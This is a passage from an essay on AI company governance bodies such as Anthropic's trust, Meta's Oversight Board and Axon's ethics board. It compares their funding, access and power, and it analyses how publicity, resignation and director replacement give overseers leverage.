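| Budget | Can request company resources | $280 million committed through a separate trust by 2022 | Money for its own investigations | No separate endowment |
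| Access | Broad right to request information, with exceptions | Answers to questions about cases and policies | Wide access to the health business | Briefings on planned products |
| Power | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Binding decisions on posts; advice on policy | Advice and published reports | Advice and published reports |
| Outcome | Appointed several directors; no working majority from May to at least October 2026 | Changed decisions on posts and some policies | Closed after a reorganization | Influenced two products; most members resigned |

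Meta's Oversight Board has the most secure funding, and its decisions on posts are the only binding ones in the table. Anthropic's trust has the greatest potential power, because a new majority of directors chosen by the trust could change the whole company. DeepMind's reviewers were in some ways better placed than either body to discover a problem, but they had the least power to act on it.

### What publicity and resignation can achieve

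Publicity gives an adviser influence only if someone else can act on the news, such as a customer who can cancel an order or an official who can open an investigation. It works best when the plan is easy to understand and the company can still drop it without losing much. Most people could quickly form an opinion about armed drones in schools, but would find it much harder to judge a dispute over whether an AI model's test results were reliable.

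Overseers also have to be free to speak publicly. Companies often share information on condition that members keep it secret, and some of it could help criminals or competitors. A body can agree in advance that it may disclose a disagreement and the general reason for it, but not the technical details. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. Trustees could use it to record any important advice the company rejected, though a yearly report would come too late to affect most releases.

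Resignation attracts more attention because members give something up, but a company may decide it can bear the cost. Suppose an ethics board opposes three plans worth $2 million, $4 million and $9 million to the company, and a public resignation would cost the company $5 million in lost business. A credible threat to resign would stop the first two plans but not the third. If the members resign over the third, the company still gains $4 million from it, and no members are left to threaten resignation over the next $2 million plan.

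If the members stay and accept the $9 million plan without protest, managers may doubt that they would ever leave, and the threat of resignation will stop working even for small plans. The members could publish their objection and stay, as Axon's board first did. They could also agree among themselves on a few actions by management that would make them all resign, such as lying to them about a serious incident.

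Timing matters more for resignations than for most other sanctions. Members of Axon's ethics board left while the company could still cancel its plan, whereas the members of NASA's safety panel resigned months after the loss of Columbia. Members who leave one at a time also send a weaker signal. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and several have left for other work or at the end of a term, so the public wouldn't know that a trustee had left in protest unless the trustee said so.

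The trustees would usually do better to replace a director than to resign. If a trustee resigned in protest, the others would choose a successor after consulting the company, and the dispute would continue with one fewer objector. If the trustees removed a director, they would keep their access and could appoint someone willing to vote against management. They would need a candidate ready, because an empty seat could leave the deciding vote with the chief executive.
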